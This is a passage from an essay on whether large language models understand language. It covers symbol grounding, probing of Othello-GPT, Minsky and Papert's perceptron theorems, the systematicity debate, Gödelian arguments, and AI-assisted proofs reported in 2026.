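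They accept an even stranger consequence. Suppose someone fills an untrained network with random weights that happen to match a trained chatbot's exactly. This "Swamp LLM" would answer every question just as the chatbot does, but its states would not be about anything, because it has no training history. If this argument, the best-developed case for meaning in LLMs, is right, no conversation with a system could show whether its words mean anything.

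### Finding a board in a list of moves

Researchers can test parts of this theory. The clearest case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained to predict the next move in transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs caught in a line between two of their own. The transcripts listed only the moves, with no description of the board or the rules.

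To find out whether a network like this carries information about the board, researchers record the activity in one of its layers after each move. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from that activity alone whether a given square is empty, holds the player's disc or holds the opponent's. If the probe also succeeds on games it was not trained on, the activity carries that information, as it did in Othello-GPT.

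A network could contain information that it never uses, so the next step is to change that information and see whether the network's output changes. Nanda and colleagues changed the network's internal activity so that it represented one square as "mine" instead of "yours", and left the list of moves unchanged. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, so it had evidently been using the information to choose its moves.

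Millière and Buckner describe how to extend the method to errors. Suppose a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe detects "plural" in the model's activity at that point, and shifting the activity to "singular" corrects the verb, there is some evidence that the model made the mistake because it had misrepresented the subject. A list of right and wrong answers could not provide this evidence.

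These experiments test whether a state carries information and whether the network uses it. They can't show what the state is *supposed* to indicate, and without that, a probe reading that differs from what the experimenter expected can't count as an error. In Othello, for example, the moves so far determine the position on the board, so every experiment that fits "this state represents the board" also fits "this state summarises the moves". Coelho Mollo and Millière prefer the first description, but they base that preference on their theory of selection, not on the probe results. They concede that games are a special case, with fixed rules and few things to keep track of, and they expect prediction alone to produce states about the world only in limited domains.

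A probe also finds only what researchers train it to find. In a 2026 blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that an LLM's states may have contents that match no human concept, because its training was so unlike human life. A probe for "dog" could score well on a state that tracks something slightly different that has no name.

### Does somebody have to touch an apple?

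Harnad read the first version of the paper in 2023 and was unimpressed. He agrees that people can learn most words from other words, but says a dictionary can't be "indirect all the way down" and that people have to learn the first thousand or so words by recognising and handling things. A correspondent suggested that LLMs are like blind people, who know a lot about colour from what sighted people tell them. Harnad answered that blind people connect what they hear to their own experience, through touch, hearing and everything else they do, while an LLM has no experience to connect it to. He also thinks that the move from symbols to vectors changes nothing, because vectors are symbols too.

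Coelho Mollo and Millière object that adding sensors to a system doesn't give its words meaning. A camera turns an apple into an array of numbers, and linking the word "apple" to those numbers only links one representation to another. Something must still make the numbers about apples. They are right about this, but Harnad also requires the system to pick out apples and do the right thing with them. The two sides disagree about whether meaning requires that ability or whether the right history can take its place.

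Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach a verdict close to Harnad's by a more formal route. They compare what a careful person could conclude by consulting reliable writing with what readers take an LLM to have told them. For a person in situation $h$, the model is sound if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h)\subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

meaning that every statement in its answer is one that the writing supports. A hallucination is any statement outside that set. Suppose two people type "What is the capital of Georgia?", one of them planning a trip to the Caucasus and the other a trip to the American South. The sources support Tbilisi for one and Atlanta for the other. The model receives the same words from both, so a fully safe answer may contain only what is right for both of them, and neither city on its own will do.

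The standard in this formula is agreement with what people have written, so a lucky true guess counts as a hallucination and a falsehood that the sources support does not. In the framework, people also have a direct route to the world, through experience, that LLMs lack. Floridi and colleagues conclude that LLMs circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded.

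It is unclear how much of Floridi and colleagues' argument Mandelkern and Linzen would need to reject. Both groups say that an LLM's words are connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text. They disagree about whether this indirect connection is enough for the words to refer to things, as Mandelkern and Linzen hold, or only avoids the symbol grounding problem, as Floridi and colleagues hold.

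Harnad, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, says that LLMs are cheating and that "circumvent" is too generous a word for it. Turing's test asks whether a machine can converse indistinguishably from a person, and Harnad grants that LLMs pass it, but with "a superhuman database of crib notes". For him the purpose of the test was to find out how minds produce language, and we can't learn that from a machine that draws on nearly everything people have written. This is a reasonable objection to LLMs as an explanation of human language, but not to claims about what they can do, since Harnad accepts that they pass the test.

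### The frog's fly and the map of Mars

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Florin Cojocariu (2026) objects to applying to LLMs a theory that explains meaning in frogs by selection history. A frog's nerve cells indicate things in the same world that selects them, and the frog itself goes hungry if they make it strike at shadows. Training selects an LLM for producing acceptable text. The judges who prefer "Canberra" as the answer for Australia's capital are in touch with the facts, but the model receives from them only a signal to make some kinds of text more likely. Cojocariu argues that the model's selection history therefore borrows its connection to the world from the judges.

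He makes a similar point about information. The frog's cell stops firing when the fly leaves, but an LLM's weights wouldn't change if every fire in the world went out tonight. Fires are only among the remote causes of the weights, a relation he calls causal ancestry. He calls the fly's relation to the cell causal coupling, and he thinks the theory needs coupling.

Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an LLM from Earth to Mars. Their language soon changes, because going outside now means entering a lethal near-vacuum and "heavy" things weigh less. The LLM keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers write.

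This prediction is doubtful because LLMs are trained on a good deal of text about Mars, and one told in its prompt that its users live there does not need retraining to stop recommending fresh air. Cojocariu could reply that the prompt is more text written by people who are coupled to Mars, but then the example no longer predicts a mistake.

Coupling is also a demanding requirement. Nobody's thoughts about dinosaurs are coupled to dinosaurs, yet we can think about them through bones and books. Cojocariu's best reply would be that we began with things we could see and touch, and built the rest on those. He believes that a child comes to think about cats through her own encounters with them before she learns the word "cat", and that this order can't be reversed. This is close to Harnad's thousand words, but Cojocariu adds that the encounters must matter to the creature that has them.

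Cojocariu also cites evidence about LLMs themselves. People use "dog" differently when they describe a particular dog jumping onto a couch and when they remark that dogs are social animals. In an LLM's vector space, sentences about a particular dog lie closer together than sentences about dogs in general. He had predicted this, since the difference leaves traces in what people write. But someone who thought that LLMs represent dogs would have predicted it too, as Cojocariu more or less admits, so the finding doesn't favor either view.

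### Cameras, tools and robot arms

Chatbots trained only on text are going out of date. Models now take in images, use software tools and sometimes control robots. These additions might settle the question for anyone who accepted the robot reply, but theories disagree about which of them help give a model's words meaning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding images does little by itself to give a model's words meaning. CLIP, an early model trained on images and text, learned to match photographs with their captions. Its training required only that it pair the right picture with the right words, so they doubt that its states could have the function of representing anything beyond that match. They think a model trained only on text but then corrected for factual accuracy has a better claim to representing the world, which would surprise anyone who thinks that text-only models mainly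 lack sight.

A body alone does not give a system's words meaning either. In the robot system SayCan, an LLM breaks a spoken instruction into simple steps and a separate controller carries them out. If the arm drops the cup, nothing in the LLM changes. Newer vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, instructions, the positions of their own joints and records of movements. Training keeps the internal states that help the robot do what it was asked. The complaint about borrowed selection is much weaker here, because successful action selects the states, rather than a judge's approval of a sentence.

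Tools weaken the complaint about coupling. An agent that reads a thermometer through a software connection will report a different number when the room cools, although the thermometer's own reading changes too. Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask whether the meaning in such a case belongs to the language model, its current state, or the whole loop of model, memory and instruments. Searle's critics had the same trouble identifying what understood Chinese.

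Harnad's requirement is the easiest to apply. He wants a robot that can learn to recognise and handle the things its basic words stand for, and eventually do everything a person can do with them, which he calls the robotic Turing test. Today's robots have begun to do some of this but are far from doing all of it. Cojocariu would require still more, because he denies that training on large batches of recorded data amounts to meeting things one after another with something at stake. He thinks a camera attached to a system trained that way would give it data but not encounters of this kind.

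### Predictions and verdicts

Some claims in this debate are about performance. Bender and Koller said that a system trained on form would be no help to someone facing a bear, but LLMs can give useful advice. Floridi and colleagues say that hallucinations are intrinsic to the design of LLMs. Anyone can measure how often a model hallucinates, and if the rate kept falling towards zero, their claim would matter less, though it might still be true. Those who think that text leaves something out could also name a task that requires what is missing. It would have to be a task that people can do after reading a description and models can't, since one that requires hands or eyes would show only that LLMs lack them.

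Other claims can't be tested this way, and their defenders mostly say so. Cojocariu argues that no test carried out in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language. The Swamp LLM commits Coelho Mollo and Millière to something similar. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting under their blog post, goes further and rejects the search for the right causal relation. He writes that a thermometer correlates with temperature but understands nothing, and that "adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle". If he is right, this applies to a robot that has lived among us for fifty years as much as to GPT-2. Another commenter on the post saw that the argument is also a problem for brains, which seem to be made of causes too, and asked how the chemicals in our own heads come to mean anything.

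A critic who holds such a view can't use the failures of current chatbots as evidence for it. Success at diagnosis, or at advice about bears, doesn't prove the critic wrong either, because it could mean that the job didn't require meaning or that the system has it, and nobody can tell which from the score.

Unlike most of the critics, Harnad has said what would change his mind. He is ready to believe that a synthetic robot means what it says, even one radically different from us, if it acts on its own and nobody can tell its abilities from a person's over a lifetime. Searle had already considered a robot of that sort in 1980 and concluded that it would not mean what it said.

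## Did arguments aimed at neural networks alone do any better?

Searle's argument covers every possible program, so no robot that engineers build could count against it. Two other famous arguments addressed only neural networks. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote about an early kind in 1969, and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn wrote about the networks of the 1980s. Both pairs described fairly exactly the kind of network they meant. Networks have changed a great deal since, so we can check whether these narrower arguments did better.

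### What a perceptron cannot see

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied machines that decide whether a picture fits a pattern. Each machine has a set of detectors, each of which outputs 1 or 0 based on part of the picture. The machine answers yes if the weighted sum of these outputs exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights and the threshold but never the detectors.

With only two inputs to add up, such a machine cannot manage exclusive-or, the task of answering yes when exactly one of them is 1. The reason fits into one equation. If $f$ is the total minus the threshold, then whatever the weights are,

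$$f(1,0)+f(0,1)=f(0,0)+f(1,1)$$

because each side counts both weights once and subtracts the threshold twice. Exclusive-or would need a positive left side and a right side of zero or less.

Much larger machines fail because of the same equation. One example uses a figure with three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short upright piece joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both pieces go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is. If one goes up and the other down, all three bars are connected. The figure is therefore connected exactly when the two ends differ, which is exclusive-or again.

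Now suppose each detector covers only a small circle, much narrower than the bars are long. No detector covers both ends, so each end adds the same amount to the total whatever the other end looks like. The equation then holds for the four figures, and the machine must get at least one wrong. Minsky and Papert used four figures like these to prove that no perceptron with such detectors, however many it has or however long it is trained, can tell whether a figure is connected.

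Other tasks that sound just as hard turned out to be easy. A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A machine can test this with detectors that each cover only three points. Each detector checks whether two points are in the figure while a third point on the line between them is not, and the machine rejects the figure if any detector finds such a gap.

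All these results depend on restricting the detectors, because a detector that covered the whole picture could do the entire job alone. Minsky and Papert acknowledged this, writing that there is "little to say about all perceptrons in general". If the restriction is on how many points a detector takes input from, and not on how far apart they are, testing whether a figure is connected still requires very large detectors. On a grid of 100 by 100 points whose edges wrap round, some would need input from many hundreds of points each.

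### From a theorem to a verdict

Minsky and Papert had much less to say about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons to many layers was "sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. They had some evidence from perhaps a hundred groups that had experimented with such machines. The machines usually did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse on harder ones, and making them bigger seldom helped much.

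Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, recalled that many readers took *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were dead as models of the mind, when he and Minsky had shown "something much less than this". He accepted some of the blame, because the book had misleadingly suggested that one-layer machines were central to the whole approach. He also admitted to some hostility, since he thought that research on networks was wasting money and effort. But he blamed the misreading mainly on the culture of AI, in which everyone was looking for a single mechanism behind all intelligence and so wanted to know whether networks were good or bad. He and Minsky had asked what networks were good *for*, and more than half of their book was about surprising things that perceptrons can do.

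Olazaran, who studied the controversy as a sociologist, connects the official reading of the book with the rise of symbolic AI, which was becoming an established field with its own funding and authority. That seems right, because the people who built networks already knew about the limits the theorems described. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, had written openly about its trouble with connectedness. His colleague David Block replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970 that the simple perceptron was only a first step, and that people can't see at a glance whether a complicated figure is connected either.

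The builders lacked a way to train more than one layer. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried for years to find one, failed, and turned to adaptive antennas. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up on networks around 1965 and built Shakey, the symbolic robot that Dennett later wrote about. Both groups changed direction before the book came out, so it can hardly have caused them to.

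In the 1980s more researchers began training networks with backpropagation, a method that works out how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. Papert described a small network that learned exclusive-or this way after 2,232 rounds of training. He asked whether one should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. He and Minsky suspected that the new networks worked only on toy problems, and he warned that networks "scale very badly".

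The warning was wrong. The networks that now diagnose patients and write software are vastly larger than that one, and size is a large part of why they work. Papert was right that nobody in 1988 had a theory showing that larger networks would perform well, but they did anyway. Minsky, still annoyed in a later interview, blamed a "false rumor" for persuading people that new training methods had overcome the old limits. He said the problem remained for networks with many layers but no loops. Such networks may well have limits of their own, but the 1969 theorems don't establish them. The proof about connectedness applies only to networks in which each detector covers a small region and a single weighted vote produces the answer, whereas a transformer directly compares distant parts of its input in layer after layer.

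In his foreword to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) says the right question is what Minsky and Papert understood that later researchers, perhaps including today's, have missed, not whether the book killed research on perceptrons. One candidate is their habit of asking which computations take few resources on a given machine and which take many. Their own forecast about deeper networks would have benefited from such analysis.

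### Systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that networks were the wrong kind of theory of the mind. Their main evidence was systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book. A native speaker who can say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat can also say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but someone who has only memorised the first sentence may have no idea how to say the second.

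A classical theory, on which the mind works on structured symbols, explains why someone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can build one has what it needs to build the other. The networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn considered have a node, or a pattern of activity, for each thought, and the only relation between nodes is that activity in one affects activity in another. Such a network could have a node for John's loving the girl and none for the girl's loving John. It could also draw a certain inference only from premises it "acquired on Tuesdays".

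Breaking the thoughts into smaller features doesn't necessarily help. Geoffrey Hinton had proposed features that combine a thing with its role, such as "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one who is loved". If these are two unrelated features, a network could still have one without the other.

Connectionists could reply that people can build a systematic network. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed, but said that this doesn't explain why the networks found in nature are all systematic. If networks can just as easily be unsystematic, something must ensure that nature produces only systematic ones.

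This demand is fair, but classical theories don't fully meet it either. A symbolic grammar produces both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" if it has one class of noun phrases that can come before or after the verb. A programmer could instead write a grammar with separate classes for subjects and objects, and put "the girl" only among the objects. That system would still be classical, but it would produce the first sentence and not the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage with separate classes like these, but this doesn't follow from their having symbols. So a classical theory also needs something further, perhaps a fact about learning or evolution, to explain why minds are systematic, and a connectionist could appeal to the same sort of fact.

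The rest of the argument is about networks that *are* systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn would count a network as a classical machine if its representations had parts and its operations responded to how the parts were arranged. They had no objection to such networks, but said the networks would show how the brain carries out thinking without offering a new theory of thinking. They pointed to the VAX, a computer of the time. Its circuits are also a network of elements that switch when their input crosses a threshold, but nobody would explain its programs by describing those circuits.

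Together these points imply that connectionist networks either fail to explain systematicity or merely implement a symbolic machine. Like Fodor's later argument about abduction, this argument is about how to explain human thought. The argument puts almost no limit on what a network can do, because Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a symbolic machine.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did make one claim about ability. People can handle longer sentences and sums if they have more time and a pencil and paper, which suggests that only their memory is limited, not their knowledge of language or arithmetic. A Turing machine can likewise be given more tape and remain the same machine. But a network, they wrote, gets more memory only by getting more units, which changes the machine, so networks "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory". This was a reasonable claim about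 the networks of 1988, but a transformer that writes its intermediate results to a file and reads them back gains memory without any change to its weights. A classicist might object, correctly, that the file contains symbols. The network and its file would then fall under the other half of the dilemma, as an implementation of a classical architecture, and the claim that networks lack this ability would no longer hold.

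### Training on invented languages

An LLM can handle both "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry", but this is weak evidence that it can recombine familiar parts, since its training text contains nearly every kind of sentence. To test a network for this ability, researchers invent small languages and leave some combinations out of the training data. For example, a word may appear only as a subject in training and only as an object in the test.

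Millière and Buckner report that ordinary transformers get nearly everything right on tests of this sort, where a known word appears in a new place. The transformers fail almost completely on tests that require a new structure, such as a phrase nested more deeply than any in training. Later researchers attributed some of these failures to the tests. Certain structures always occurred at certain positions in the training examples, and the networks had learned the positions. When researchers rewrote the examples to remove such accidental patterns without changing what the examples meant, the same kind of network did significantly better.

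Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried a different kind of training in 2023. They gave a transformer a long series of small tasks, each with its own randomly generated language. Memorising any one language was useless, so the network had to work out the rules of each new one from a few examples. As a made-up illustration, if "mip" means jump, "tor" means walk, and "mip gub" means jump three times, the network should work out that "tor gub" means walk three times.

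Lake and Baroni compared the network with people on new instructions of this general kind. The network was as accurate as the people and made the same characteristic mistakes. People are not perfectly systematic on such tasks because they bring expectations that sometimes mislead them, and the network had learned similar ones.

Critics soon found failures that look much less human. According to Millière and Buckner, the trained network made mistakes on trivial variations of structures it had learned and couldn't handle more repetitions than its training had included. Its performance also depended on arbitrary details, such as which label went with which meaning. The critics concluded that the network had no real rules, only a very sophisticated form of pattern matching.

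The sensitivity to labels is the most damaging of these findings. Someone who had grasped the rule for "gub" would hardly notice if "mip" and "tor" swapped meanings, and systematicity is mostly that indifference to particular words. The failure with extra repetitions is harder to interpret. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves excuse people who can't understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", because such sentences overload memory. A connectionist could make the same excuse for the network. Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark about pencil and paper suggests a way to test that excuse, by letting the network write down its steps. If it still fails on the longer cases, the trouble is probably not memory.

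Lake and Baroni showed that training can make a standard network about as systematic as people are on one family of tasks. Their result refutes the claim that a network without built-in symbols would always fall short of people on such tasks. It doesn't explain why people are systematic about nearly everything they can think about, and the network was trained on thousands of random languages, which is not how people learn to talk.

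### Variables inside a transformer

Behavioural tests don't show how a network gets its answers, so researchers have also looked inside networks, especially for variable binding, which means keeping track of which value belongs to which item. A program that stores $x=3$ and $y=5$ must return 5 when asked for $y$, and 3 if the values are swapped. Symbolic programs do this routinely, but critics long doubted that neural networks could.

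Millière and Buckner describe a study in which researchers trained a transformer on an artificial task and found that it had developed circuits that use parts of its vectors as a memory with addresses, somewhat like an ordinary computer's. They also describe how another group worked out how a transformer recombined parts in a similar task. Some of its attention heads, the separate attention operations within a layer, passed on information about position, and others fetched the item a function would be applied to.

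A third study found a mechanism in actual language models. Suppose a text says that Jerry has the key and Paul has the map. The model adds one vector, which acts as a tag, to its representations of "Jerry" and "key", and a different one to those of "Paul" and "map". In a simplified version with invented numbers, the first tag is (1, 0), the second is (0, 1), and the model reserves two coordinates for these tags. To answer what Paul has, the model selects the object whose tag matches Paul's. Multiplying Paul's tag by each object's tag, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results gives 1 for the map and 0 for the key. If the text had said that Paul has the key, "key" would have received the tag (0, 1), and the same steps would have selected it.

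It isn't clear which half of the dilemma this supports. Fodor and Pylyshyn require a classical representation to contain its constituents as parts, as the written formula "A&B" contains "A". Adding vectors usually blends them, much as 3 and 4 add up to 7 but aren't parts of it. But if the tags have their own coordinates, anyone can read the tag and the name separately, which is close to having parts. A classicist can say that the model has reinvented symbols, while a connectionist can say that it does what symbols do by other means. Whether such models implement a classical architecture is still in dispute.

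### An argument that can absorb success

The charge of mere implementation is hard to refute because a network's success tends to count as evidence for the charge. If a network is not systematic, Fodor and Pylyshyn can cite it as a failure. If it is systematic and researchers find structure inside, they can call the structure classical. If nobody knows how it works, they can say it must have such structure somewhere. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks that their designers or others had proposed as answers to the challenge, and notes that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that any of them succeeded.

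The charge has definite content, however, because Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a classical machine as one whose complex representations have constituents as parts and whose operations respond to that structure. A counterexample would be a reliably systematic network that researchers understand thoroughly and whose representations have no such parts. Nobody has found one, and finding one would require a much more complete account of a large model than anyone can give today.

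Even if every systematic network turned out to be classical, the word "merely" would understate the discovery. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that networks were essentially machines for statistical inference, and that association does not respond to structure. Yet nobody wrote the tags for Jerry and Paul into a language model; they arose because adjusting weights to reduce prediction errors happened to favour them. If the tags are symbols, then statistical learning can produce symbols, and the classicists of 1988 had no account of how it could.

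### Narrow and general arguments compared

The theorems in *Perceptrons* have held up better than any of the arguments about computers in general. Anyone can check the equation for exclusive-or in a minute and see which machines it doesn't cover. People took much longer to see that Dreyfus's regress applied only to programs with explicit rules for relevance. Jaeger and colleagues' version covers every algorithm, but that breadth makes it hard to test.

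Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument falls in between. Their complaint about unrelated nodes is a good objection to the specific design it addresses. A transformer differs from that design because it starts from the same vector for "John" and applies the same matrices to it wherever the name occurs in a sentence. That doesn't guarantee systematicity, but it means that the two thoughts about John and the girl have something in common from the start. The charge of mere implementation, however, applies to any network anyone might build, which makes it so hard to test.

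A narrow argument also has a drawback, since it doesn't apply to the next design. Minsky and Papert wanted "more general insights" and thought that one could get them only by studying specific examples. When they went beyond their example to predict the future of deeper networks, they had only their intuition, and it misled them. They did say that their minds might be changed if someone discovered a powerful theorem guaranteeing that a many-layered machine would learn, as a theorem already did for the perceptron whenever suitable weights exist. Instead, a training method that usually works without such a guarantee proved them wrong.

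## Have mathematical theorems set firmer limits on machine intelligence?

Minsky and Papert's equation applies to one kind of machine, but other theorems apply to every computer that anyone could build. Since 1961, critics of AI have tried to derive a limit on machine intelligence from these theorems. If such a derivation worked, no change of design could overcome the limit.

Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that critics need a mathematical or logical proof to establish that some part of thinking is not computable, because computability is a mathematical notion. His model is Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether a program will halt. No proof about thinking has won the same acceptance.

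Rapaport also sees an obstacle in the fact that "thinking" is not a mathematical term. Anyone who wants to prove something about it must first define it mathematically, and no theorem can establish that the definition is the right one. Such an argument therefore needs a premise that connects its theorem to people and machines. The theorems below are sound, and nearly all the disputes are about these premises.

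### Five kinds of scepticism

Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they assert.

| Kind of limit | Claim about human-level language |
|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No Turing machine can produce it |
| Intractable | A computer could produce it, but only with an infeasible amount of computation |
| Unlearnable | An efficient program for it may exist, but no feasible amount of data would train a model to do it |
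| Insufficient representational capacity | Models of this design cannot encode what the job takes |
| Category error | Producing it is not a computational process in the first place |

He also separates "cannot" from "may be unable to", because the first needs a proof and the second is only a conjecture.

Guerzhoy's sorting helps in assessing the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues applied to language models in 2021. He takes the phrase to compare LLMs with n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model can't add numbers of arbitrary length, because when the numbers are long enough, the digits it needs fall outside that span. This is a provable limit on the representational capacity of n-gram models, but critics still have to show that LLMs share it.

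### The mathematician and the machine

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his incompleteness theorem. Let F be a system of axioms and rules, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, whose proofs a computer could check. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its denial, then there is a sentence about whole numbers that F can neither prove nor disprove. (This is the slightly stronger form that later became standard.)

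Gödel coded proofs as numbers, which turns a statement about what F can prove into a statement of arithmetic. He could then construct a sentence $G_F$ that is true exactly if F does not prove it:

$$G_F \iff F \text{ does not prove } G_F$$

Suppose F proved $G_F$. Checking a proof is simple arithmetic, so F would also prove that a proof of $G_F$ exists. By the equivalence, F would then prove that $G_F$ is false and so contradict itself. A consistent F therefore does not prove $G_F$, which makes $G_F$ true.

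The Oxford philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument against mechanical minds in 1961:

1. Suppose some machine can do all the mathematics that a certain person can do.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so the arithmetic it can prove consists of the theorems of some system F.
3. F is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove $G_F$.
5. The person understands Gödel's proof and can see that $G_F$ is true.
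6. So the person can do some mathematics that the machine cannot, which contradicts the first step.

The argument doesn't mention how the machine works, so if it is good it covers LLMs as well as the programs of 1961.

Hilary Putnam had pointed out the problem with the fifth step a year earlier. Gödel's proof shows the person only that *if* F is consistent, $G_F$ is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that $G_F$ is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to contain all the mathematics that this person could ever do, and people are not good at judging whether such a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

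Lucas replied that anyone who claims a particular machine is his equal must say whether it is consistent. An inconsistent machine is no model of him, and if the machine is consistent, he can assert its Gödel sentence. But the opponent may not know whether it is consistent. If the opponent does know and tells Lucas, somebody could tell the machine too, and it could then derive $G_F$ from the conditional just as he does. The machine would now be a slightly stronger system with a new Gödel sentence, but to assert that sentence, Lucas would need to be told that the stronger system was also consistent.

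The philosopher C. H. Whiteley applied the argument to Lucas himself with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. The sentence is therefore true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. This does not show that other people are better at mathematics than Lucas.

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and tightened it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later version is about computations that never stop. Suppose all programs are numbered, and mathematicians use a procedure A that stops on the pair (q, n) only if program q never stops on input n. If A is always given the same number twice, it is a program with a single input, so it has a number, k. Running program k on input k is then the same computation as running A on the pair (k, k). If that computation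 stopped, it would follow that program k never stops on input k, which is a contradiction. The computation therefore never stops, and we can establish this by reasoning although A cannot.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians don't establish truths by following an algorithm that they know to be sound, that is, never wrong. They could still be following an algorithm that is too complicated for them to recognise as sound, or one that is sometimes wrong. Penrose argued against both possibilities, for instance by treating mathematicians' errors as slips that they can correct. But a complicated and fallible procedure is what one would expect of a brain that evolved to do other things. Turing had said in a 1947 lecture that theorems of this kind set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that isn't claimed to be infallible. David Chalmers added in 1995 that, given some plausible assumptions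 about belief, believing in one's own soundness leads to a contradiction even without assuming that the mind is a machine.

Penrose later proposed that the brain uses a physical process that no Turing machine can simulate. Guerzhoy classifies the direct argument from Gödel as "uncomputable", but notes that it often amounts to a charge of category error. Gödel's theorem supplies only the fourth of Lucas's steps. It does not supply the premise that people can know their own consistency, and hardly anyone who has studied the argument accepts that premise.

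New versions of the argument still appear. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) treats an LLM as a finite set of rewriting rules and training as a succession of such sets. Each set has its own undecidable proposition, so no finite amount of training eliminates them all. Much the same is true of a mathematician who adopts new axioms from time to time, if her beliefs form a consistent system at all. An LLM's outputs certainly don't, since it sometimes asserts both a claim and its negation. The result also gives no reason to think that the undecidable propositions include any question people want answered.

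### What machines proved in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

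In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by patient searching, made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

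The Riemann hypothesis happens to be the sort of statement that Penrose's argument is about. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved it equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number $n$ greater than 1,

$$\sigma(n) < H_n + e^{H_n}\ln H_n$$

where $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the numbers that divide $n$, and $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. For 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality only just holds. A program could try 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stop at the first failure. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if that program never stops. Penrose thought that recognising such facts drew on an understanding that no computation could reproduce, and here a computer did a large part of the recognising.

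How much of the proof to credit to Claude is open to some argument. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A follower of Penrose could credit the understanding to Alpöge. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026) describes the work behind a smaller result in more detail. Mathematicians wanted the largest exponent $\alpha$ for which a certain inequality holds, because a larger exponent meant that an algorithm needed fewer steps, and they hoped for 1. They put the problem to ChatGPT Pro, pointed out its errors over several rounds, and suggested a change of direction when its methods seemed hopeless. ChatGPT Pro then proved the inequality for $\alpha = 3/4$. This looked like a partial success until it turned out to be close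 to the best possible result, since no exponent above 0.753 works.

The Gödelian arguments apply only to a machine that never contradicts itself. The model discussed here is not such a machine, since it makes mistakes and recovers from them with help. In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, the reliability came from Lean, which can check a proof without insight.

At least for a great deal of what mathematicians do, the record contradicts Penrose's claim that a computation could not reproduce what mathematical understanding enables people to do. Either a computer had some understanding when it found these proofs, or understanding matters less to mathematical achievement than he thought.

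None of this affects Gödel's theorem. Each proof in Lean is a theorem of a formal system, so no number of such proofs could show a machine going beyond every formal system. But the same is true of the human proofs that people have translated into Lean. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that the company published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. If mathematicians have a power that no formal system can match, proving that theorem didn't require it. Penrose's proposal about physics in the brain also survives, because it is a claim about neurons, to be confirmed or refuted by what physicists and biologists find there.

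### Dr. Ingenia's problem

A more recent argument uses a theorem about learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Her data is free of error and bias, and she can use any learning method, present or future. They then try to prove that she would still fail.

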